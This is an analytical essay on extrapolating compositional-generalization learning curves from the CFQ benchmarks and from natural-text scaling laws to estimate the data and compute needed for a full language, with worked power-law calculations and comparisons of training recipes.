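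In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how knowledge relates to size in 93 publicly available models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of obscure factual questions that a model answers correctly rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its size, and size accounts for 91% of the variation. Estimating a model's size from its score still leaves a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction. Li fitted the line to real models and did not derive it from the 2-bit constant.

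This history suggests that the form of a law is more likely to transfer to natural text than its constants, because both successful predictions about natural-text models relied on a fresh calibration with natural text. If the same is true of error curves, \*-CFQ could show what shape to expect, but researchers would still have to measure the exponent on English.

### How many questions for 1% error?

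Nobody has published the following calculation. It applies the power-law formula to the error rates that Tsarkov and colleagues measured on U-CFQ, which has 212 grammar rules, to estimate how many training questions would bring the error down to 1%. The estimate covers only this small fragment of English and is not yet scaled up to the full language.

At compound divergence 0.6, the error was 69.9% with 309,395 training questions and 43.6% with 1,031,270. Those two points give the exponent, and the exponent gives the data needed:

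```
a = log(0.699 / 0.436) / log(1,031,270 / 309,395)
  = log(1.603) / log(3.333)
  = 0.392

N = 1,031,270 × (0.436 / 0.01)^(1 / 0.392)
  = 1,031,270 × 15,200
  = 1.6 × 10^10
```

The calculation gives 16 billion questions, about 1,600 times as many as U-CFQ contains. If we start from 618,790 questions instead, where the error was 58.2%, the exponent is 0.57 and the result is about 800 million. The table repeats both calculations at other divergences and adds a 5% target. Each slope is calculated between the size in the second column and 1,031,270 questions.

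| Compound divergence | Slope measured from | Exponent | Questions for 5% error | Questions for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 309,395 | 1.00 | already reached | 4 million |
| 0.2 | 618,790 | 0.98 | already reached | 4 million |
| 0.4 | 309,395 | 0.39 | 48 million | 3 billion |
| 0.4 | 618,790 | 0.49 | 23 million | 600 million |
| 0.6 | 309,395 | 0.39 | 260 million | 16 billion |
| 0.6 | 618,790 | 0.57 | 47 million | 800 million |

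The estimate at divergence 0.2 is the most convincing. From 309,395 questions onwards, the error is almost exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, and reaching the target would take only four times the largest training set. The curve at divergence 0.1 is a reason for caution, because its exponent drops from 0.78 to 0.30 at the largest sizes. Extending that last stretch gives 7 million questions for 1% error, more than on the harder test. The drop could be noise, since the last two errors are 2.1% and 1.8% with margins of 0.3 and 0.2 points, or it could be the start of a plateau. If the curve at 0.2 also flattens above 1%, more data alone will never get this network to the target.

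At divergence 0.6, the measurements don't yet form a straight line. From 103,132 questions upwards, the exponent between successive sizes rises from 0.19 to 0.26 and then to 0.57. On an optimistic reading, the warm-up period is ending and the curve will soon fall as steeply as the one at 0.2. If the exponent were 1 from here on, 45 million questions would be enough to reach 1% error. But a line from the 10,314-question point to the last one, which includes the slow start, has an exponent of 0.18 and reaches 1% error at 2 × 10¹⁵ questions.

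The steep final stretch may not be reliable. At every divergence from 0.3 to 0.6, the exponent between the two largest sizes is 1.5 to 2.7 times the exponent for the stretch before. If this steepening marked the end of a warm-up period that lasts longer at higher divergence, it should not appear at the same training size every time. The splits may be the cause instead, because the largest training set takes up more than 40% of the pool of questions and leaves the splitting algorithm less choice. If so, 0.57 is too steep, and the estimate of 16 billion is more believable than 800 million.

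Measurement error makes the gap between those two figures less meaningful. If the error at 309,395 questions is at the top of its 95% margin and the error at 1,031,270 is at the bottom, the estimate falls from 16 billion to about 2 billion. The opposite case gives about 300 billion. Both cases are unlikely, but they show that two points with ordinary error bars only weakly constrain an estimate for a target so far away.

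The 1% error target lies 15,000 times past the largest training set here, which is far even compared with successful extrapolations. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) cites a May 2026 post by Will Held titled "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit". Going 300 times past the largest training set here would mean about 310 million questions, where an exponent of 0.39 predicts an error of about 5%.

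A smaller experiment could narrow the range. With 5 million training questions at divergence 0.6, the predicted error is 23% if the exponent is 0.39, 18% if it is 0.57, and 9% if it is 1. U-CFQ already contains enough questions for this. The experimenters would have to draw the splits from a larger pool, which lowers accuracy on its own, so they would also need to repeat some of the smaller training sizes with splits from that pool.

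The estimate depends far more on the choice of test than on the choice of fit. Moving from divergence 0.2 to 0.6 raises it from 4 million to 16 billion, a factor of about 4,000, while switching between the two fits at 0.6 changes it by a factor of 19.

### What to count

The next step in the proposal is to relate the benchmark to a larger language, and the result depends on which features one counts. The only evidence in \*-CFQ is the rise in the error plateau between rule sets. X-CFQ's plateau is about three times B-CFQ's, so if the plateau grows as a power of the number of features, the exponent is log 3 divided by the log of the growth in features. Grammar rules increase from 192 to 405, which gives an exponent of log 3 / log 2.11 = 1.5.

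N-CFQ provides a check. Its plateau nearly matches X-CFQ's, so the table uses a factor of three for both. This makes the N-CFQ exponents slightly too high.

| Unit counted | Growth, B-CFQ to X-CFQ | Exponent | Growth, B-CFQ to N-CFQ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.94 | 1.7 | 1.10 | 11 |
| Grammar rules | 2.11 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 13 |
| Non-leaf grammar rules | 1.35 | 3.7 | 1.27 | 4.6 |
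| Question patterns | 1.70 | 2.1 | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Domain size | 32.45 | 0.3 | 1.28 | 4.5 |

A good unit should give about the same exponent in both comparisons. Total rules and domain size give very different ones. Doubling domain size, for example, would raise the plateau by only a quarter based on X-CFQ, but 22-fold based on N-CFQ. Non-leaf rules come closest to agreement, with exponents of 3.7 and 4.6.

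An "effective" feature may therefore be mostly a way of combining phrases, although a few added rules and one small network are weak evidence. If so, this is worrying for the proposal, because with an exponent of 3.7, doubling the number of non-leaf rules would raise the plateau 13-fold, and a few more doublings would take it past 100%, which is impossible. The power law must therefore break down at some point, and a full language may well lie beyond it. All these exponents also describe the error of a fixed network, so they don't measure how much extra data a wider language needs.

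### The missing compute curve

Tsarkov and colleagues used the same amount of compute for every main run, so their experiments cannot show how error falls with compute. To convert a number of questions into FLOP, we therefore need a second assumption, about how large the network should be.

The compute of a single run is easier to estimate. The settings list a batch size of 4,096. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (Popel and Bojar, 2018) explains that in tensor2tensor, the software behind these experiments, this is the approximate number of tokens in a batch, not the number of questions. The software counts only the longer of the input and output in each training pair, and the batch size applies to each graphics processor (GPU) separately. A run of 500,000 steps on one GPU therefore covers about 2 billion tokens.

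The network has about 2.5 million parameters, leaving aside its small vocabulary tables. This assumes two layers to read the question, two to write the query, and the default feed-forward width of 2,048, which is not among the settings that the team changed. Morris and colleagues list 667,000 parameters for a GPT-style model that is also two layers deep and 128 wide, but it has no separate layers for reading the input and its feed-forward layers are narrower. The standard rule then gives:

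C ≈ 6 × 2.5 million × 2.05 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This estimate is too high by up to a factor of two, because question tokens pass through only half of the network and query tokens through the other half. It is too low if a run used several GPUs, but Tsarkov and colleagues do not say how many they used. With eight, the total would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

The token count also reveals a problem with the data estimate. At an assumed average of 50 tokens per question–query pair, a one-GPU run processes about 41 million pairs. That is enough to go through a million training questions about 40 times, but it would cover only about one in 400 of 16 billion questions, and adding the rest could not lower the error. If the training budget stays fixed, the curve must flatten long before 1%, so extrapolating to 16 billion questions assumes a larger budget.

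How much larger depends on the network. The next table compares two extremes for the 1% target at divergence 0.6, again at 50 tokens per pair. One keeps the 2.5-million-parameter network and trains it on every question once. The other sets the network's size by the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Questions | Tokens | Compute, same network | Compute, 20 tokens per parameter | Parameters at that ratio |
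|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 41 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 billion |
| 16 billion | 780 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 39 billion |

The two data estimates differ by a factor of 19, but the compute estimates span a factor of about 300,000. For the larger dataset, the choice of network alone changes the compute by a factor of 15,000. Neither extreme is likely to be right, because the small network may be unable to reach 1% error at all, and the Chinchilla ratio may give a far larger network than needed for questions generated from a few hundred rules.

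The capacity results give a rough idea of the network size needed. Even at a generous 1,000 bits per rule, X-CFQ's 799 rules would fit into 400,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and the network has 2.5 million. Memorizing the dataset would take more. X-CFQ has 713,137 question patterns and about 1.85 million query patterns. Picking out one query pattern takes about 21 bits, so a plain lookup table would need at least 15 million bits, three times what the network can hold at the same rate. By this estimate, the network is large enough to store the rules but too small to memorize the patterns. The size assumption depends on how much spare capacity training needs to find the rules, which is unknown.

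Researchers could measure it with a moderate amount of compute. The whole divergence experiment took at most about 10,000 runs, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each run used one GPU. That is less than three times the compute needed to train a single model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Repeating the experiment with a network ten times as large would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and testing only a few well-chosen sizes and divergences would take a small fraction of that.

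## The case that there is no stable curve to extrapolate

More runs with larger networks would make the \*-CFQ curves more precise, but those curves may describe a training recipe rather than a language. A recipe here means everything the experimenters choose: the network, any earlier training, the number of steps, the answer format and the way examples are presented to the model. If a new recipe shifts the curve or changes its slope, the old curve no longer shows how much data the language requires. Most of the evidence for this view comes from 2020 to 2022, when researchers tried a series of new recipes on CFQ.

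### What pretraining changed

Tsarkov and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. In the same year, *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer et al., 2020) tested T5, a family of Google models already trained to fill in missing words in English text. It fine-tuned these models on CFQ, continuing to train all their parameters on the benchmark's questions and queries.

Pretraining helped T5 on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits but left most of the questions unsolved. The smallest model, with 60 million parameters, answered 21.4% of questions correctly when it started from random parameters and 28.0% with pretraining. The largest pretrained model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 40.9% correctly.

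The effect was much larger on one SCAN test and negative on another. On the split where "jump" appears only on its own in training, pretraining raised the smallest model's accuracy from 1% to 84%, and the next size up reached 99.5%. On the split where the test commands are longer than those in training, pretraining lowered accuracy from 19% to 11%, and the largest model reached only 2%. Furrer and colleagues suspect that pretraining mainly helps a model treat similar words alike, which would explain why it helps on the "jump" test but not on the length test.

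Changes to network design also had inconsistent effects across benchmarks. One architecture built for SCAN scored 98.8% on the "jump" split but 7.1% on CFQ's hard splits, where an ordinary Transformer scored more than twice as high. A method that nearly eliminates error on one benchmark may therefore increase it on another, even though both test compositional generalization.

### Three ways to use a larger model

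Two years later, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues measured the effect of model size in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They used five T5 models and three sizes of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, and adapted them to each task by fine-tuning, prompt tuning or in-context learning. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of artificial inputs placed before each question. In-context learning involves no training and instead places a few solved examples before the question.

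The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over CFQ's three hard splits.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | 27.8 | 0.0 | – |
| T5-base | 31.8 | 0.7 | – |
| T5-large | 38.7 | 9.7 | – |
| T5, 3 billion | 39.4 | 26.4 | – |
| T5, 11 billion | 36.7 | 38.1 | – |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 34.0 | – | 1.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 53.4 | – | 4.3 |
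| PaLM, 540 billion | – | – | 8.4 |

Extrapolating from these results gives a different answer for each column. Between the smallest and largest T5 models, error falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.025 for fine-tuning and 0.09 for prompt tuning. Halving the error would take a model nearly a trillion times larger with fine-tuning and about 1,900 times larger with prompt tuning. Neither forecast is reliable, but both columns use the same models, questions and scoring, so the difference between them comes entirely from the adaptation method.

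CFQ was the most favourable dataset for fine-tuning. On the others, accuracy generally stayed flat or fell as models got larger. Accuracy on COGS stayed between 89% and 91% for every T5 model. On human-written calendar requests, with only eight training examples that combined two skills, accuracy was 16% for the smallest T5 model and 11% for the largest. Larger models produced fewer badly formed outputs but were more likely to repeat familiar patterns. For "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest model correctly looked up the user's team, while the largest just named the event "Team Meeting".

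In-context learning improved steadily with size but stayed weak. When an ordinary search tool chose the examples, PaLM-540B scored 8.0% on CFQ's hard development questions, close to the 8.4% on test questions in the table. Only about 13 examples fit in its input on average. A search that used the correct query to find the most helpful examples raised the test score to 22%, so the choice of examples accounted for much of the weakness.

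Qiu and colleagues also cut CFQ's training set from about 96,000 examples to 1,000. Accuracy dropped for every model and method, but prompt tuning was less sensitive to the cut than fine-tuning. This matters more for the \*-CFQ proposal than the effect of model size does, because it suggests that the slope of the data curve depends on the method. The smaller training set also left the T5 models room to improve on the random split, yet larger fine-tuned models still did worse than smaller ones. A lack of room to improve therefore does not fully explain the flat curves.

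The study ran each configuration only once per split. It also tuned settings such as the learning rate only on smaller models, which may have put the largest ones at a disadvantage. Some of the flatness could disappear with better tuning, though that would itself change the recipe.

### Decomposition prompting

Within months, another team overturned the discouraging result for in-context learning. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on both text and code. Their method builds on least-to-most prompting, in which a model solves a series of increasingly difficult subproblems. The original version had reached 99.7% on SCAN with 14 worked examples, but CFQ has more complicated sentences and too many database relations to fit into one prompt. The new version has three steps:

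1. The model breaks the question down grammatically. Separate prompts, each with its own examples, tell it to find the clauses, then the noun phrases and the verb phrases. The result is a tree of phrases.
2. A program selects between 4 and 35 solved examples from a pool of 1,000. It first looks for questions with a similar structure, ignoring the actual words. "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" becomes "What V N that M and M V", where V is a verb, N a noun and M a name. It then looks for examples that contain the individual phrases.
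3. The model translates a series of simpler questions taken from the tree, such as "What was produced by an art director", before it translates the full question. Each answer stays in the prompt as an example for the next one.

The simpler questions must be complete sentences because the translation of a phrase depends on its context. "Art director" can translate to a relation between a person and a film in one query and to a person's profession in another.

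Codex averaged 95.0% on the three hard splits, with scores of 94.3%, 95.3% and 95.5%. The previous best system, a specialized architecture called LeAR, scored 90.9% using all 95,743 training examples. Drozdov and colleagues used about 1% of that data. On COGS, their method scored 99.2% with a pool of 89 hand-picked examples.

Decomposition accounts for only part of this success. On 500 questions from the first hard split, Codex scored 80.8% when given only question–query pairs as examples, and 94.4% with the full method. PaLM-540B had scored 10.5% on that split. Codex had been trained on much more code, and the simpler method took a vote among 16 attempts. The team had also spent about an hour giving 52 database relations readable names, removed redundant clauses from the queries, and ignored differences in clause order when scoring. The same preprocessing changed a fine-tuned T5 model's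 accuracy by no more than two points, so the value of a data format also depends on the rest of the setup.

### What a new recipe does to the estimate

The table below compares these results with the \*-CFQ data curve. Its last column shows how many questions Tsarkov and colleagues' small network would need to reach the same error, based on their measurements at compound divergence 0.6. Where that error lies beyond the measured range, the column gives two figures, calculated from the steeper and shallower slopes in the worked estimate.

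| System | Error on CFQ's hard splits | Labelled examples | Examples needed on the \*-CFQ curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 82% | 96,000 | 130,000 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 59% | 96,000 | 580,000 |
| T5-large with a simpler query format | 20% | 96,000 | 4–8 million |
| LeAR | 9% | 96,000 | 16–56 million |
| Codex with decomposition | 5% | 1,000 | 47–260 million |

The comparison is approximate because CFQ's hard splits have a divergence of 0.7 and come from a different pool of questions. The first row is a useful check on the curve, which gives 130,000 examples for a result that took 96,000.

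The two T5-large rows, which Drozdov and colleagues took from earlier work, show how much a seemingly minor choice, the output format, can matter. A question such as "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four clauses in SPARQL, one for each pair of names. A simpler format groups the names, and a program converts the model's answer back into SPARQL. Changing the format cut the error from 59% to 20%, as much as a 7- to 13-fold increase in data would on the \*-CFQ curve. Furrer and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea and it barely helped, so the gain also depends on the details of the method.

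According to the from-scratch curve, reaching 5% error takes 47,000 to 260,000 times as many labelled examples as Codex needed. Estimates for the same full language would differ by this factor too, depending on which method they assume. If English requires 10,000 times as much data as CFQ, training from scratch would take between 470 billion and 2.6 trillion questions, while Codex would need 10 million.

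The second figure isn't a believable estimate for English either. The pool of 1,000 examples doesn't include the prompts that taught Codex to analyse CFQ's sentences, and a wider range of syntax would need more of these prompts. It also leaves out what Codex had already learned about English. Codex mainly needed the examples to learn the names of the database relations and the conventions for writing queries, so the number of labelled examples is a poor measure of how hard English is to learn.

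The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars, without any SCAN examples. An extrapolation formula that multiplies the number of benchmark examples cannot use this result, because that number is zero.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved on the 2022 fine-tuning results, but unevenly. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared two training methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, it writes eight complete answers to each question, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. Reinforcement learning alone was unstable, so each model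 first had a round of supervised training.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The reinforcement learning figures are for a reward that gives partial credit for the right parts and structure.

| Test | Llama 3.1, supervised | Llama 3.1, reinforcement | Qwen 2.5, supervised | Qwen 2.5, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
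| COGS | 81.1 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, hard splits | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but usually by only a few points. Llama's gain on CFQ equals what about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much data would give on the \*-CFQ curve. When Fu and Liu let the models try each question ten times, the two methods scored almost the same on the third CFQ split, at 83.3% and 83.6%. Reinforcement learning thus seems mostly to make a model choose correct answers it could already produce.

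The choice of pretrained model made a much larger difference. Llama with 8 billion parameters reached 81% on CFQ after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 53% for PaLM with 62 billion in 2022, although both learned from the same training questions. However, six years of better models barely changed results on longer SCAN commands, where fine-tuned Llama did worse than the 60-million-parameter T5 network that Furrer and colleagues trained from scratch in 2020.

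*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 83% on SCAN and 25% on COGS without fine-tuning when it answered directly from examples. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on SCAN and lowered the COGS score to 22%, whereas it had raised Codex's score on CFQ. These scores probably understate what current models can do, because the frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable and nobody appears to have published their results on CFQ, COGS or SCAN.

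Scores still vary widely between methods when the training data stay fixed. SLOG is a harder test that uses the COGS training set of 32,755 examples but adds constructions missing from it, such as relative clauses. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) lists scores of about 40% for T5 and LLaMA and 71% for AM-Parser, which combines a neural network with hand-written rules. Wei's system, which uses grammatical categories that specify whether a word combines with material to its left or right, scored 76%, and 91% with a better pretrained text encoder.

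A second system by the same author, which learns its combination rules from data and scored 67% overall, gives reason to doubt that the curve is smooth. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) divides two of the test categories into finer grammatical patterns and finds that the system got each pattern either entirely right or entirely wrong. For example, it handled every relative clause attached to an object but none attached directly to the subject of the main clause. A score of 41% in one category combined six patterns at 100% and four at zero.

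If other systems learn in the same way, more examples of familiar patterns will not reduce the remaining error, but a few examples of a missing pattern might remove much of it at once. A smooth benchmark curve could then be an average of many sudden steps. Its slope would depend on how soon a growing training set includes each pattern, so a differently sampled dataset would give a different slope.

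### Did the models already know the test?

CFQ, COGS and SCAN have been public for years, so pretrained models may have seen the test questions and answers. Drozdov and colleagues concluded that memorization did not explain their result. They argued that Codex did worse without decomposition, and that with decomposition it had to translate new, simpler questions that were certain not to be in its training data. The first argument is weak, because Codex still scored 80.8% without decomposition. The SPARQL queries were also rewritten in a new format, which is better evidence against memorization because a memorized query would not have matched that format.

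Fu and Liu report no contamination check. Their comparison between training methods is still fairly reliable, because both methods started from the same models. The large improvement over 2022 is less certain. The low scores on longer SCAN commands suggest that Llama and Qwen had not memorized SCAN, but they don't show whether the models had memorized CFQ.

A subtler form of contamination affects what the tests measure, even if a model has never seen the answers. COGS tests whether a model can use a familiar word in a grammatical position where it did not appear in training, but a pretrained model has probably seen it there many times in ordinary text. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested this by replacing such words with words the models had not seen in pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply, while models trained from scratch did as well as before.

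This undermines compound divergence as a measure of difficulty for pretrained models. Much of what looks new relative to the benchmark's own training set may be familiar from pretraining, so a divergence of 0.7 is a different test for Codex than for a network trained from scratch. For a similar reason, An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small Transformers from scratch on SCAN-style data. That restores control over the training data, but most developers now use pretrained models.

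### How far counting pretraining rescues the method

Tsarkov and colleagues proposed to estimate what the methods of their time would need, so a better method doesn't refute the estimate. If the curve continues to the target error, the estimate is still an upper bound on the number of labelled examples needed. But within two years, that bound was at least 47,000 times too high.

Some of the variation between recipes also reflects avoidable differences in training. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) reports that training models longer, until they had fully learned the training set, always improved average generalization on SCAN and COGS. Some is also due to chance, since runs in the original *COGS* (2020) experiments that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. *Can Constructions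 "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) argues that many near-perfect results depend on extra generated data or on drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. A forecaster could reasonably ignore such systems, but not Codex or Llama, which are general-purpose models.

Within one training recipe, progress can be quite regular. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3 models learned to combine two operations in ways they had not seen. As the number of training examples with two-step combinations rose from 0 to 250, the share of test problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of 64 attempts grew from 0% to 34%. Models with 4 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, reaching 30% and 37% respectively.

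Some evidence suggests that an exponent can be a property of the task rather than the model. In the simplest two-step task of *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the exponent linking data needs to the number of symbols was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. But these models differed only in size, and the CFQ results with 1,000 examples suggest that the slope of a curve, as well as its height, changes across methods of adaptation. If only the height changed between recipes, researchers could measure the slope once and recalibrate the curve with a few new experiments.

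The most important reply is that Codex appears to need little data only because the count leaves out pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model family from which Codex descends, on about 300 billion tokens. At 50 tokens each, the 1,000 CFQ examples add 50,000 tokens, or about one part in six million. The from-scratch network would need 47 to 260 million questions, or 2 to 13 billion tokens. With pretraining included, the newer recipe therefore used at least 20 times as much text as the older one would need.

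That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because pretraining also gave the model all its other abilities. Counting all of the pretraining toward CFQ overstates what the newer recipe needs for that benchmark, while counting only the 1,000 examples understates it. There is no obvious way to divide the pretraining between CFQ and the rest of English without already knowing how much they have in common.

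There is also no measured curve of CFQ error against total training data, including pretraining text. The CFQ studies compared models of different sizes or different amounts of task data, but they did not vary the amount of pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do so by fine-tuning versions of one model saved at different stages of pretraining, then plotting CFQ error against the total number of tokens. The curve would still apply to only one training recipe, but it would include most of the data the model learned from.

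A system meant to understand the whole language doesn't need its pretraining data divided between domains. Nearly all the data in the total would then be ordinary text, and calculating the total would no longer require the feature ratio between CFQ and English.

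## The case for estimating from natural text instead

The \*-CFQ proposal needs a feature ratio only because it starts from an artificial fragment of English. Ordinary text contains the words and constructions that people use, about as often as they use them, whereas the CFQ generator evens out the frequencies of rare and common constructions. Researchers can train models on increasing amounts of ordinary text, plot the results and extend the curve, without deciding what counts as a feature or how many features English has.

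CFQ marks each answer right or wrong, whereas a curve from natural text usually shows loss, the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next word or token, in nats or bits. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 1 in 7. A forecaster still has to decide how low the loss must be to count as understanding.

### Baidu's projections

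Hestness and colleagues at Baidu made an estimate of this kind a year before \*-CFQ, using experiments from their earlier paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They had trained word-prediction networks on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word corpus and chosen the best network size for each amount of text. Loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.066, which was almost exactly the same for two quite different designs of recurrent network, the type that came before the Transformer. For character prediction, changing the training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% but barely changed the exponent.

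This stability is the best argument for estimating from natural text. On CFQ, the slope seems to depend on how researchers adapt the model, so they need to measure a new curve for each new method. If better methods shift a natural-text curve down without changing its slope, researchers can measure the slope once and use it for many methods.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* extended these curves to targets close to the estimated entropy of English. For word prediction, the loss had to fall from 3.37 to 2.48 nats, which takes about 100 times as much data, since (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100.

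| | Word prediction | Character prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Best loss at the time | 3.37 nats per word | 1.30 bits per character |
| Target | 2.48 nats per word | 0.70 bits per character |
| Increase in data | 100 times | 971 times |
| Training text | 77 billion words | 3.4 trillion characters |
| Parameters | 24 billion | 146 billion |
| One pass through the text on one chip | 84 years | 9,600 years |

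The two targets are nearly the same. At about five characters per word, 0.70 bits per character is 3.5 bits per word, and 2.48 nats per word is 3.6 bits. But the curves are so shallow that even the choice to predict characters instead of words raises the estimate nearly ninefold, to 3.4 trillion characters, or about 680 billion words.

Computing power soon stopped being an obstacle. By the standard rule, the two projects would take roughly 10²² and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest training run in 2023 used around 10²⁵ FLOP. The loss forecasts are harder to check because developers switched to Transformers and to other text collections.

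The Baidu experiments support Tsarkov and colleagues' suspicion that a larger network would move the \*-CFQ plateau. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. But the exponent may change too. For translation, the error above the plateau fell with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two networks of fixed size, while the curve through the best network for each amount of data had an exponent of only 0.128. The exponents in the benchmark-based estimate each come from one small network, so they may be too optimistic for a series of growing networks.

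### From loss to indistinguishable text

The Baidu team took its targets from experts and from estimates of the entropy of English. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead derives a target from how long a reader would need to tell a model's text from a person's. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach.

It starts from the Chinchilla formula for the loss L. Because the floor E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the excess L − E measures how much the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities. It is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets about whether a person or the model wrote a passage. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. People miss much of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown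 factor" S. Leaving out a correction for judges who reach the wrong answer, the number of tokens needed is:

k ≈ S · ln 9 / (L − E)

Estimating from natural text relies on the assumption that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if experts cannot distinguish its work from theirs. But a model can be competent without resembling a human, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style no human would use. The method therefore gives a soft upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

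Epoch AI's default values allow a worked example. Its researchers' median guess for the slowdown factor was 53, and they put a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. For the judge to need the whole paper, the excess loss must be:

L − E = 53.1 × 2.197 / 5,600 ≈ 0.021 nats per token

The Chinchilla formula then gives the combination of model size and data that reaches this excess with the least compute. The first row below uses Epoch AI's values for the formula's constants. The second uses values from *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, which later refit the constants to data from the same experiments.

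| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Later fit | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Refitting the same experiments lowers the data estimate by a factor of about 60 and the compute estimate by a factor of about 45. The loss floor is just as uncertain, at 1.69 nats in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the later one. That difference of 0.13 is six times the excess loss a forecaster would need to recognize.

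The slowdown factor matters even more. Epoch AI took it from an internal poll, in which the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. With Epoch AI's constants, the difference between these values changes the estimated compute by a factor of nearly 4 billion. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure who wrote it, and researchers would compare them with an ideal judge. Epoch AI later described the factor as still perhaps its most subjective parameter, because it lacked reliable data.

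Epoch AI combined these requirements with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its model put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 57%, with a median year of 2029. It is too early to judge that forecast, and even a correct date would not confirm the loss calculation, because errors in the other trends could cancel out an error in the compute requirement.

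### Predicting the slope from the text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, a newer paper by Cagnetta and colleagues, addresses the more basic question of why the curve for a given text has its particular slope. Its theory assumes that the network is large enough and trains for long enough that training data is the only limit. The central idea is that more data lets a model use words further back in the text.

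The theory needs two measurements. One is how much extra context helps. Hₙ is the entropy of the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows, quickly at first and then more slowly:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

H∞ is the uncertainty that remains no matter how much context the reader has, and γ is the entropy exponent. The larger γ is, the faster uncertainty falls as the context grows.

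The other measurement is how strongly tokens at a given distance are related. In stories, "time" often comes three words after "once", because of the phrase "once upon a time". For every pair of tokens, the team compared how often they occur n positions apart with how often this would happen by chance. They arranged the differences in a table and took its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern of association in the table. This strength also falls with distance, and β is the correlation exponent:

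strength at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

A model sees only a sample of the language. With P training tokens, random error in the observed frequencies is proportional to P^(−1/2). A relation across n tokens stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), ignoring constants. Solving for n gives the longest context that the model can use:

n\*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss comes from the context it cannot yet use. Putting n\*(P) into the entropy formula gives the exponent of the learning curve:

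L − H∞ ∝ n\*(P)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β)

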